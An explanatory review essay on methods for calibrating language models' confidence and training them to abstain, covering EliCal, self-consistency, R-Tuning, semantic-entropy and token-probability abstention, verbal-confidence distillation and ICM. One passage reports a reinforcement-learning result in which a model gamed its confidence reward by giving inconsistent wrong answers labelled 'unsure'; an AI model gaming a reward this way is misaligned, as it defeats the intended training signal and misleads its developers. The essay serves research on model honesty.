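Ni and colleagues trained and tested the method on HonestyBench, which they assembled from ten public collections of factual questions that a model answers in its own words. The training questions come from five of these collections: Natural Questions (real search queries), TriviaQA (quiz questions), HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA (questions that require combining facts), and ParaRel (questions built from templates). Another 37,904 questions from the same five form the in-domain test. The out-of-domain test has 32,805 questions from the other five: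 SQuAD, WebQuestions, ComplexWebQuestions, MuSiQue and PopQA.

For each question, the benchmark contains answers from Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B, labeled for correctness and for agreement with the main answer. The second test is only mildly "out-of-domain" because, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge, it uses the same question format as the training data, and most questions in both come from Wikipedia.

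### What a thousand labels add

These are the AUROC results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone (no correctness labels) | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| 1,000 correctness labels alone | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| Both stages (EliCal) | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| All 567,647 correctness labels alone | 0.862 | 0.858 |

Ni and colleagues say EliCal reaches about 98% of the performance of full labelling. But guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so comparing only the part above 0.5 is more informative. By that measure, EliCal achieves 95% of what full labelling achieves in-domain, while 1,000 labels alone achieve 65%. The saving in labels is still very large.

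On both tests, a thousand correctness labels alone did better than half a million self-generated labels alone. Stage one trains the model to imitate self-consistency, and twenty-sample self-consistency itself has an AUROC of only 0.736 in-domain and 0.702 out-of-domain. Results for the five in-domain collections show where it falls short:

| Questions | Self-consistency | Stage one alone | 1,000 labels alone | EliCal |
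|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| TriviaQA | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| HotpotQA | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| ParaRel | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

On the first three datasets, the self-generated labels are more useful than the thousand correctness labels. On 2WikiMultihopQA, self-consistency predicts correctness about as well as guessing, probably because many questions compare two things, such as which of two films came out first, so wrong answers tend to be the same. The gains there and on ParaRel come mainly from the correctness labels.

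The mix of questions affects this comparison. A random thousand labels would include about 530 from 2WikiMultihopQA and ParaRel, the largest training collections, and only about 155 from TriviaQA. The self-generated labels might well have come out ahead if the training set had contained more trivia and fewer comparison questions.

Stage one also helps on 2WikiMultihopQA, where on its own it ranks answers little better than chance. Training on the same thousand labels reaches 0.82 when it starts from the stage-one model, compared with 0.76 without it. Ni and colleagues compare the two stages to pretraining and fine-tuning. In their account, the first stage adapts the model's activations to judging its own knowledge, so the second needs few examples. The model may instead learn from the labels which kinds of question make self-consistency misleading, and the experiments do not distinguish between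 these explanations.

### How far the result carries

The thousand labels come from the same five collections as the in-domain test, so those results apply to a developer who can label a sample of the kinds of questions the model will face. Ni and colleagues also used the in-domain test questions to choose which saved version of each trained model to evaluate. They did this for every training method, so it does not necessarily favour EliCal. But those questions have 37,904 correctness labels, and a developer with only a thousand would have to set some aside for this choice.

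EliCal's out-of-domain average looks as good as its in-domain average partly because Ni and colleagues weight each collection by its size. PopQA, where EliCal reaches 0.92, makes up 43% of the questions. On the other four collections, EliCal reaches 0.78 to 0.80. If all collections count equally, the average is 0.841 in-domain and 0.817 out-of-domain, so EliCal does somewhat worse on new collections. Most of the apparent advantage of correctness labels over self-generated ones in the out-of-domain test also comes from PopQA. Its questions are built from templates, as ParaRel's are, which may help the labels transfer. On WebQuestions and ComplexWebQuestions, stage one alone does better than a thousand correctness labels alone.

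MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, is a harder test of transfer because all the training questions call for free-form answers. Ni and colleagues found that EliCal ranked answers on MMLU better than training on labels alone, even when the label-only model had all 567,647 labels. With that many labels, the two methods were almost equal on the in-domain test. This suggests that a model trained on correctness labels partly learns the peculiarities of the collections they come from. Similarly, *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reports that probes trained to predict how widely a model's samples vary in meaning detected errors on new kinds of questions better than probes trained on correctness labels.

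Stage one needs few samples per question. With two instead of twenty, self-consistency used directly as the confidence score falls from 0.736 to 0.680 in-domain, but EliCal trained on the two-sample targets still reaches 0.844 in-domain and 0.848 out-of-domain. This works because squared error is lowest when the score equals the average target across questions the model represents similarly. If the model gives its main answer 70% of the time, a two-sample target is 0 with probability 0.09, 0.5 with probability 0.42 and 1 with probability 0.49. Each target is a poor estimate, but they average 0.70, and the errors largely cancel across half a million questions.

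In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) use the same property without correctness labels. They compare two responses to each question, pool the results across questions, and fit a confidence score that needs only one response per question when the model is in use. The method improved calibration across five tasks and nine reasoning models. Their mathematical guarantee covers how well the score matches self-consistency, but not accuracy.

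In Ni and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B, combining stage one with the thousand labels gives a lower expected calibration error than using either alone. Stage one alone has an error of 0.13 in-domain and 0.24 out-of-domain. Adding the labels cuts it to 0.05 and 0.06, while the same labels without stage one give 0.15 and 0.12.

One rival method, Thermometer, comes close on this measure, with 0.06 and 0.07. It adjusts confidence by temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a temperature before converting them to probabilities. When a model chooses between "yes, this answer is correct" and "no", a raw score difference of 4 means 98% confidence. Dividing by a temperature of 8 reduces that to 62%. Ni and colleagues found that the scaling methods they tested mostly used temperatures between 5 and 10, which pulled all the confidences towards the model's average accuracy. Thermometer's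 AUROC is only 0.59 in-domain, so its confidences are a poor guide to which answers to trust, despite their low calibration error.

Stage one contributes less in larger models. EliCal's in-domain advantage over training on the same thousand labels alone is 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.09 for the 14-billion-parameter version and 0.05 for the 32-billion one. EliCal's score hardly changes (0.844, 0.833 and 0.844), while the score from labels alone rises from 0.734 to 0.793. If this continued, stage one would add little to today's largest models. But three models from one family are weak evidence for that forecast, and size is not the only factor, since the advantage is also just 0.05 for the much smaller Llama3-8B. EliCal reaches 0.795 there, not far above the 0.774 that twenty-sample self-consistency achieves with no training.

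Using the labels more effectively might narrow the gap further. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained LoRA adapters on graded answers from six Llama 2 and Mistral models. On a version of MMLU without answer options, training on about 1,000 graded examples beat the label-free methods they tried and worked almost as well as training on 20,000. By contrast, Ni and colleagues' label-only model improved a lot with more labels.

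Two differences in design may explain this. Kapoor and colleagues gave the model both the question and its proposed answer, and had it judge correctness by choosing between two words, which draws on its existing ability to judge an answer. Ni and colleagues' label-only model receives only the question and has to learn a new output layer from scratch. Stage one may help partly by providing a starting point that a well-chosen prompt could also provide.

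Kapoor and colleagues also tested what such a score measures by keeping the correctness labels but replacing the answers in the training data with wrong ones, so the model could learn only which questions tend to produce errors. The resulting score was clearly worse than the normal one but as good as a probe on the unmodified model. Mistral 7B was also better at predicting Llama 2 7B's errors than Llama 2 7B was. A score like EliCal's, which is computed without an answer, may therefore reflect general knowledge of which questions are hard more than special access to what one model knows.

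### A score beside the answer

EliCal's score comes from the added output layer. The model's text does not change, because Ni and colleagues froze the original parameters to preserve its ability to answer questions. A user who asked about the 1904 Olympics would still read "Paris" in the same confident sentence, and would learn of the low score only if a developer displayed it or wrote a rule that used it. The results therefore apply to the calibrated honesty of the model together with its score. They do not show that the model's words become more honest, and they are not evidence about its sincerity.

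A separate score can still be useful. Ni and colleagues turned it into a yes-or-no prediction of whether the model would answer correctly, which a system could use to decide when to look something up. When labels were scarce, EliCal made this prediction more reliably than training on labels alone. Setting the cut-off took more labels, though, because they used 20% of each test set to choose it. In a study with 181 participants, Kapoor and colleagues found that people relied more on a model's answer when an informative confidence score was high, and generally ignored scores that were random. The scores helped the weakest participants most and did less for average accuracy.

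Some researchers have tried to train models to state their confidence in their output. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) counts how often each answer appears among a model's samples and uses held-out questions to convert that frequency into a probability of being right. It then fine-tunes the model to add a phrase such as "with very high confidence" to its answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trains reasoning models to state the score that a calibrated probe computes from their activations.

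This kind of training can go wrong. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested it on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Before training, the model claimed near-maximum confidence in 98% of its answers to TriviaQA questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and set the target confidence by how many were correct. (He calls this self-consistency, but it requires an answer key.) Following his preregistered plan, he trained only on the 1,107 questions where the most frequent answer was correct. Nearly all the targets were then 95%, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from, and AUROC fell to 0.509.

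Cacioli then ran an unplanned experiment that trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same confidences in shuffled order stayed at 0.501. The model trained on unshuffled confidences almost always stated 5% or 95%. Answers it gave 95% confidence were right 77% of the time, and those it gave 5% were right 22% of the time, so it separated good answers from bad ones but remained badly calibrated.

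The model's accuracy also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. Training on wrong answers cannot fully explain this drop, because accuracy fell by the same amount in the first run, which used only questions the model usually got right. EliCal avoids the drop by not changing the model's answers.

### Which free signal ranks answers best

EliCal's first stage uses self-consistency as its training target because Ni and colleagues found it the best of the signals that need no training. In-domain, Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.736, against 0.672 for the confidence it stated when asked and 0.648 for token probability corrected for length. Ten examples in the prompt raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.689. But on the out-of-domain test, stated confidence with ten examples did slightly better than self-consistency for the same model (0.711 against 0.702), and for Qwen2.5-14B self-consistency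 did worse than several other signals.

In September 2026, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues found that stated confidence had a higher AUROC than self-consistency, the reverse of Ni and colleagues' result (*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*). They asked DeepSeek Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions and dropped one whose answer was disputed. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, while agreement between the answer and three further samples had 0.765 and 0.790. Ni and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA were 0.702 for stated confidence and 0.902 for self-consistency.

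Several design differences favour stated confidence in the newer study. Meyer and colleagues' models gave their confidence along with a specific answer, whereas Ni and colleagues asked how confident the model was of answering the question correctly. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) argues that a fair comparison requires every score and the correctness label to refer to the same answer.

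Meyer and colleagues also measured agreement more crudely. They used three samples, which allow only four possible scores, so many answers tie. They matched answers by their text, using TriviaQA's lists of accepted variants, while Ni and colleagues had a language model compare meanings. In Ni and colleagues' data for TriviaQA, using two samples instead of twenty lowers AUROC from 0.902 to 0.830, and comparing wording instead of meaning lowers it to 0.750 with twenty samples. The number of samples and the matching method could account for much of the difference in how well agreement performed.

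The sample is very small. DeepSeek made nine errors and Sonnet eight, so moving one DeepSeek error from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change its AUROC by 0.11. On four of DeepSeek's nine errors, all three extra samples gave the same wrong answer. Such an error can at best tie with a right answer, and AUROC counts a tie as half, so DeepSeek's agreement score could not have exceeded 1 − (4/9) × 0.5, or 0.78. The measured score of 0.765 is close to that maximum.

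Meyer and colleagues also checked by hand every answer that text matching had marked wrong, but not the answers it had marked right, so some errors may remain. Of the 14 DeepSeek answers marked wrong, four were right and one was the disputed case. Without this check, several confident and correct answers would have looked overconfident. A method that relies on a thousand labels is vulnerable to the same labeling errors.

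The models themselves probably matter as well. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested 24 free signals on four models, with up to 500 questions from each collection. For agreement they used five samples and a small model that judges whether two answers support or contradict each other. With the procedure held constant, the order on TriviaQA still changes from the weaker models to the stronger ones:

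| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48% | 0.737 | 0.838 |
| Qwen3-30B | 72% | 0.692 | 0.844 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 0.735 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 0.787 | 0.724 |

One would expect this if better models lose their scattered errors first and keep the consistent ones. But the pattern did not hold on CoQA, a collection of questions about a supplied passage, where agreement did better for all four models even though their accuracy was between 82% and 96%. Other comparisons are also mixed. Kapoor and colleagues found that agreement between ten samples ranked answers poorly and that stated confidence did better. Ding compared the signals on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini and found no clear winner.

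Combining signals was more dependable in Wang and Zhang's tests. Averaging a model's stated confidence over five samples raised AUROC from 0.722 to 0.808 across three collections and four models, compared with an average of 0.783 for the best signal based on agreement alone. Also asking the model to divide its confidence among several candidate answers raised AUROC to 0.825. Meyer and colleagues' simpler combination, the mean of stated confidence and three-sample agreement, slightly helped DeepSeek and slightly hurt Sonnet, but neither change was statistically reliable.

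A model's stated confidence also depends on how the question is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the model's confidence using equivalent wordings, such as asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The scores changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. If answers were accepted only when confidence was above 0.8, the change in wording alone would have reversed 4% to 9% of decisions.

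Ni and colleagues tried only self-consistency as the target for stage one, but these comparisons suggest that other signals that need no correctness labels are worth testing in stronger models. One candidate is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct, which had an AUROC of 0.920 for DeepSeek and 0.959 for Sonnet in Meyer and colleagues' test. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses this probability to train a model's stated confidence without correctness labels, and reports 56% to 78% lower calibration error across four small models. Another candidate is the pretrained model that the chat model was built from. *BaseCal* (2026) uses it to score the chat model's answers, because the pretrained version was better calibrated in all three model families it examined.

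## Abstention training without correctness labels

A confidence score like EliCal's affects what a user reads only when a rule uses it to decide whether the model answers or abstains. Under the usual rule, the model answers if its score is above a threshold and otherwise says "I'm not sure". A developer can apply the rule outside the model, with a program that withholds low-scoring answers, or use it to build training examples that teach the model to abstain by itself.

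The threshold stated in a prompt has little effect on small open models, although prompting would be simpler than training. Moon (2026) tested twelve versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. With a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point.

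### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and a developer ranks the answers by confidence score:

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 with the highest scores | 18 | 2 | 10% |
| The top 40 | 33 | 7 | 18% |
| The top 60 | 44 | 16 | 27% |
| The top 80 | 50 | 30 | 38% |
| All 100 | 52 | 48 | 48% |

Without labels, the developer has the ranking but not the last three columns. The ranking is enough to control how often the model abstains. A threshold just below the sixtieth score gives 60% coverage, which should roughly hold for similar questions. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set thresholds this way on half of each test set, and the abstention rate on the other half was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. But the developer could not tell from the scores that 27% of the answers are wrong, because a model with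 more misconceptions could produce the same scores and a much higher error rate.

With labels, a developer who accepts at most 20% wrong answers can see that the model should answer the top 40 questions. A developer who adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer would choose the top 60, because 44 right minus 16 wrong gives 28, the highest net score in the table.

A hundred labels give only a rough estimate of the error rate, since 7 errors in 40 answers are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 32%. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) presents an algorithm that accounts for this uncertainty. It sorts a labelled set by confidence, searches for a threshold by repeated halving, and accepts a threshold only if an upper bound on the error rate, not just the observed rate, is below the target.

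Labels made a large difference in tests on a real model. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 TriviaQA questions and asked it whether each answer was correct. The probability it gave to "True" was its score. The model had to score above 0.65 to answer in one test and above 0.85 in another. With the raw scores, it answered 71% of questions on average, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Terven and colleagues then used 500 labelled questions to convert the scores into realistic probabilities. At the 0.65 threshold, the model now answered 40% of questions, and 23% of those answers were wrong. At 0.85, it answered two of the 2,000 questions.

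Those 500 labels moved the threshold without changing the order of the answers. To improve the order, Terven and colleagues trained a separate scorer on 2,000 more labelled questions. Averaged over both thresholds, coverage rose from 20% to 31%, and the share of wrong answers fell from 23% to 14.5%.

Fewer labels may be enough to set a threshold. In one of Moon's tests, a wrong answer lost three times as many points as a right one gained, so answering was better than abstaining only when the chance of being right was above 75%. Always abstaining scored zero. OLMo 3 7B scored −0.89 with unadjusted confidence scores, −0.04 after adjustment with 100 labels, +0.02 with 200 and +0.04 with 2,540. However, the labels have to come from questions like those the model will answer. When Moon adjusted confidence scores on TriviaQA and applied the same threshold to PopQA, the models did worse on average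 than if they had always abstained.

### The earlier recipes

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that uses correctness labels, which later studies compare against. The model answers each training question once, and the method checks its answers against an answer key. Every training example contains the correct answer from the key, followed by "I am sure" if the model got the question right or "I am unsure" if it got it wrong. Later versions usually replace the whole answer with an abstention when the model got the question wrong.

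Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant, R-Tuning-U, that sorts the questions without labels. It samples ten answers per question and marks the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain. The variant ranked answers better than the original method in eight of twelve comparisons. But its training examples still contained correct answers from the answer key, and the 50% split was arbitrary, so even a model that answered 90% of the questions correctly would learn to express uncertainty on half of them.

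Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, removed the key from the training examples as well. They sampled ten answers per question, grouped them by meaning and calculated

semantic entropy = −Σ (answers in group ÷ 10) × log(answers in group ÷ 10)

With natural logarithms, this value is 0 if all ten answers mean the same and 2.30 if all ten differ. The model was trained to say "I don't know the answer" when the value was above a threshold, and to give its own answer when it was below.

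Tjandra and colleagues still used labels to choose the threshold. They trained a model at each of nine thresholds, from 0.25 (abstain unless all ten answers agree) to 2.25 (abstain only if all ten differ), and kept the one that did best on 500 labelled questions. R-Tuning has no threshold to adjust, so it doesn't need this step.

Each model's score was its distance from a perfect record, in which it answers every question correctly. On short questions from unfamiliar datasets, the average distance was 0.473 for semantic entropy, 0.508 for R-Tuning and 0.525 for the untrained model. Some of semantic entropy's advantage over R-Tuning may come from the choice among nine thresholds.

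An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, found the opposite order on questions like those in training. Their reliability score measures how well a model answers what it knew before training and abstains on what it didn't. With Llama-3-8B, R-Tuning scored 79.0, semantic entropy 76.6 and R-Tuning-U 75.2. R-Tuning also came first with Qwen2.5-7B. All three methods made the models abstain far too much on new kinds of questions. The untrained Llama model answered 68% of TriviaQA questions correctly, but after training on another dataset it answered only 20% to 26% of them correctly.

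An and Xu's method uses reinforcement learning. It rewards the model for labeling its answer "sure" when at least half of ten sampled answers agree with it, and "unsure" otherwise. It also rewards correct answers, which requires labels. When An and Xu removed the correctness reward, the model abstained on almost every question. It could get the confidence reward by giving inconsistent wrong answers and labeling them all "unsure". This was possible because the confidence signal comes from the model's own sampled answers during training, so training can change the signal as well as the abstentions.

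### Token probability in place of labels

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, avoided this problem by computing the signal once, before training. Their August 2026 study asks whether a model's token probabilities can replace correctness labels in an R-Tuning-style recipe. The model writes its most likely answer, and its confidence is the mean log-probability of the answer's m tokens:

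s = (1/m) × Σ log Pr(token given the question and the earlier tokens)

Averaging the token log-probabilities corrects for answer length. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has about the same total probability as a ten-token answer with probability 0.9 for each token, roughly 0.35, but the first scores −0.51 and the second −0.11.

Asaria and colleagues ranked the training questions by this score. They set the training target to "I'm not sure" for a chosen fraction at the bottom of the ranking and to the model's own answer for the rest. They then fine-tuned the model with low-rank adapters, the same kind of small addition that EliCal uses.

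They compared this method with four other conditions:

- The untrained model.
- Standard fine-tuning, which trains the model on its own answers to every question and never on an abstention.
- Labelled abstention, which uses the same recipe but abstains on the questions the model got wrong according to the answer key.
- An up-weighting control, which gives low-confidence questions more weight in training instead of replacing their answers with an abstention.

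The last condition tests whether extra practice on hard questions could explain an improvement.

The six models were Llama and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Asaria and colleagues used 700 questions for development and 700 for testing, drawn from PopQA and TriviaQA. No person, place or other entity appeared in both sets. Gemma 2 27B judged the test answers, and because it belongs to neither model family, there is less risk that it favours answers like its own. Before training, the confidence score had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.86, so it separated right from wrong answers fairly well even in the smallest model.

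These are the shares of answered questions that each model got wrong:

| Model | Untrained | Trained with labels | Trained without labels | Coverage without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
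| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

Both kinds of abstention training cut the error rate far more than standard fine-tuning, which changed it by at most about four points. The up-weighting control left the error rate unchanged, though Asaria and colleagues ran it on only 250 questions and graded it by text matching.

### Testing the claim of parity

Asaria and colleagues conclude that the label-free method is competitive with the labelled one, citing 95% confidence intervals that overlap for every model. They acknowledge that this is a failure to detect a difference and does not show that the methods are equivalent.

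The test could have missed a fairly large difference. Qwen3-1.7B answered about 56 of the 700 questions and got about 16 wrong, so its true error rate could be from about 18% to 41%. Even for Llama-3.1-8B, which answered about 266, the margin of error is four or five percentage points either way. Comparing the two methods question by question would have been more sensitive than checking whether separate intervals overlap. The intervals also exclude variation between training runs, because Asaria and colleagues trained each model only once per condition.

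The comparison is supposed to be at matched coverage, since a model that answers fewer questions can answer only the easier ones. But the labelled method's coverage ranged from about 15% to 50%, while the label-free method answered only 8% of questions on Qwen3-1.7B. On Qwen3-4B, the label-free method's coverage was at least six points lower than the labelled method's. Some of the label-free method's lower error rates may therefore come from answering fewer questions.

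To match the coverage, Asaria and colleagues set each model's label-free threshold according to how often the labelled version answered. That threshold therefore depended on labels, because the labelled method gets its abstention rate from the number of questions the model got wrong. The study shows that token probability can replace labels in deciding which questions to abstain on, but a developer without labels would still have to guess how many to abstain on.

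Low coverage also means fewer right answers, which the error rates don't measure. If the untrained Llama-3.1-8B answers everything, it gives 56 right answers and 44 wrong ones per 100 questions. After label-free training, it gives about 32 right and 6 wrong. For Qwen3-8B, right answers fall from 42 to about 16 per 100. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

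Asaria and colleagues trained the model to abstain so that it could be used without a separate scorer. They did not directly compare this with an external gate that applies the same scores, so it is unclear what the training adds beyond convenience. Trained abstention can also be brittle. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain at stated thresholds, using labels to adjust its confidence. At a threshold of 75%, the model answered 1% of questions, but when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, it answered more than 93%.

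Moon's experiments also raise doubts about whether such a model learns what it knows itself. The OLMo model chose which questions to answer no better than a rule based on how often other models got them right, so it may have learned which questions are generally hard. Kapoor and colleagues' results suggested the same for confidence scores. In a single run on Qwen2.5-7B, however, training on the model's own record worked better than training on another model's. Asaria and colleagues had no control of this kind. Their model could plausibly have learned which questions are generally hard, because errors were two to three times as common on the rarest entities as on the most popular ones.

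### Confident errors

Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all items were confident errors, meaning wrong answers that scored too high for the threshold to catch. This figure cannot describe the results in the table, where the highest share of all questions answered wrongly is 7%, for Llama-3.2-1B (19% coverage times a 38.5% error rate). It must come from a looser threshold that lets the model answer many more questions, but the paper does not specify the threshold or the model. A strict threshold can remove most confident errors, but only by also discarding many right answers.

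The label-free recipe also trains the model to repeat these errors, because above the threshold the target is the model's earlier answer, whether or not it was correct. The labelled recipe replaces every answer marked wrong with an abstention, so it trains on a wrong answer only when the grading missed the error. Asaria and colleagues acknowledge the problem but do not report whether training makes the model more certain of its mistakes.

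Tan and colleagues also found that token probability is weak at detecting errors the model repeats. On TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.85 when the errors varied between samples and 0.62 when the model gave the same wrong answer every time. The AUROC for the probability of "True" dropped less, from 0.80 to 0.68, so that probability might make a better training signal.

Some confident errors occur on questions the model can answer correctly, so they are not misconceptions. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) first found questions that a model answered correctly every time when asked directly. They then used other harmless prompts that led it to answer some of the same questions wrongly. Across their tests, 9% to 43% of these errors came with high certainty. This range covers only errors on questions the model could answer, so it is not comparable with the 36%.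 Abstaining on these questions is better than answering wrongly, but worse than giving the right answer, which the model already has.

### Training without examples of doubt

The data in Asaria and colleagues' standard fine-tuning condition contained no abstentions, and training on it barely changed the error rate. Cacioli's April 2026 attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence shows how a training set can accidentally lose its examples of doubt.

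For most of the 2,000 training questions, the model's ten sampled answers were either all correct (963 questions) or all wrong (729), with the other 308 in between. Cacioli's preregistered filter, meant to avoid training on wrong answers, removed all 729 questions with no correct samples, which were the ones with the lowest confidence target, 5%. After training, the share of answers with near-maximum confidence had risen slightly, to 98.4%, and the preregistered rules required the project to stop.

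If a stated 5% is treated as an abstention, the model from the later run without the filter answers about 50% of the questions and gets 23% of those wrong, compared with 50% wrong if it answers everything. The control model with shuffled targets fitted its training data equally well but did no better than chance on new questions, so a good fit in training does not show that such a method works. An abstention target would have avoided the original dilemma, because "I'm not sure" can replace a wrong answer without removing the question.

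The fix also appeared to help on MMLU, which was not in the training data. Accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, and the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Part of the gain may come from a change in format, since the retrained model gave short answers that began with the option letter. The shuffled control does not show whether it did, because a program could extract an answer from only 66 of its 498 responses.

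The targets and the filter both relied on TriviaQA's answer key, so neither the failure nor the fix tests label-free training. The count of correct samples had an AUROC of 0.999 on test questions, far above the 0.90 that Ni and colleagues measured for self-consistency on TriviaQA with a different model. A label-free version would count how many samples agree, so it would assign a target of 95% to a question that the model answered ten times with the same wrong answer.

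## Models that label true and false statements for themselves

The abstention recipes above score each question separately. Judging many statements together might catch some of the confident errors they miss, since a falsehood that seems plausible by itself may fit badly with hundreds of other statements. This is the idea behind recent work on unsupervised elicitation, which tries to get a model to apply a concept it already has, such as truth, without external labels.

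Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation* (June 2025). The method searches for the true and false labels that fit together best according to a pretrained model, then fine-tunes the model on them. They reported that this was nearly as accurate as training on an answer key. Later work found that simpler methods do about as well on the same small datasets, and that ICM is hard to reproduce.

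### How ICM chooses labels

Each item in the dataset is a short text that ends with a claim and the words "I think this Claim is", which the model completes with "True" or "False". One item, from a test of common misconceptions called TruthfulQA, pairs the question of which cities get less rainfall than Boston with the claim that San Francisco and Los Angeles do.

ICM scores a labelled set D in two ways. The first, mutual predictability, measures how easily the model can guess each label from all the others. The algorithm puts the other items and their current labels into the prompt, and looks up the probability that the model gives to the remaining label:

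P(D) = Σ log Pr(yᵢ given xᵢ and all the other labelled items)

Here xᵢ is an item and yᵢ is its label. Pretrained models are good at continuing patterns in a prompt. If the labels follow a concept the model has, the examples make that concept clear and each label easy to guess. Random labels have no pattern, so they score badly.

Mutual predictability has a trivial solution, which is to give every item the same label. The second measure, logical consistency, discourages this by counting the contradictions, I(D). Two solutions to a maths problem that reach different answers cannot both be right, and "A is better than B" rules out "B is better than A". The full score is

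U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

The constant α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50 and lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many new labels. They chose α without using labelled data.

Their paper illustrates the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
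4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are short programs that check other code, and hacking them means passing them without solving the problem. Four statements can be labelled true or false in sixteen ways, but only four of these are consistent, because the first two statements must have opposite labels and so must the last two. The table shows three of the consistent labellings and the one that marks every statement true. The probabilities are invented, and α is 1 to keep the numbers small.

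| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the rest | P(D) | Contradictions | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −1.43 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −2.77 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |

The all-true labelling is the most predictable, but the penalty for its two contradictions outweighs that advantage. In the third row, the two pairs follow opposite rules, so neither pair helps the model predict the other's labels. The second row flips every label in the first and is logically consistent. It scores lower than the first only because the model already associates "harmless" with honesty and correct code. Contrast-consistent search gives the first and second rows the same score.

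A thousand statements have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, so ICM searches for a good one step by step:

1. Choose eight statements at random, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose a statement, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds more likely given the other labelled statements.
3. Repair contradictions. For a pair that conflicts, try every consistent combination of labels and adopt the one with the highest score if it improves on the current score.
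4. Keep the new set if its score is higher than the old one's. If the score has dropped by Δ, keep the new set anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T).
5. Lower T and go back to step 2.

T is a temperature that starts at 10 and falls during the search. At T = 10, the search keeps a change that lowers the score by 1 90% of the time, and at T = 1 it keeps such a change 37% of the time. This technique, called simulated annealing, accepts more score-lowering changes early on so that the search can recover from a poor start. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong on TruthfulQA, the final accuracy dropped only moderately. Labeling a set of 128 statements took two to four search steps per statement on average.

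### Accuracy without an answer key

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three main tasks. On TruthfulQA, the model judges whether a candidate answer is correct. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, it judges whether a worked solution is correct. On Alpaca, it judges which of two responses to a user is more helpful and harmless. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter version for the other two, with 2,000 to 2,600 training items per task. The table gives the percentage of test items that each model judged correctly:

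| Task | Untrained | Reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| GSM8K | 48 | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |

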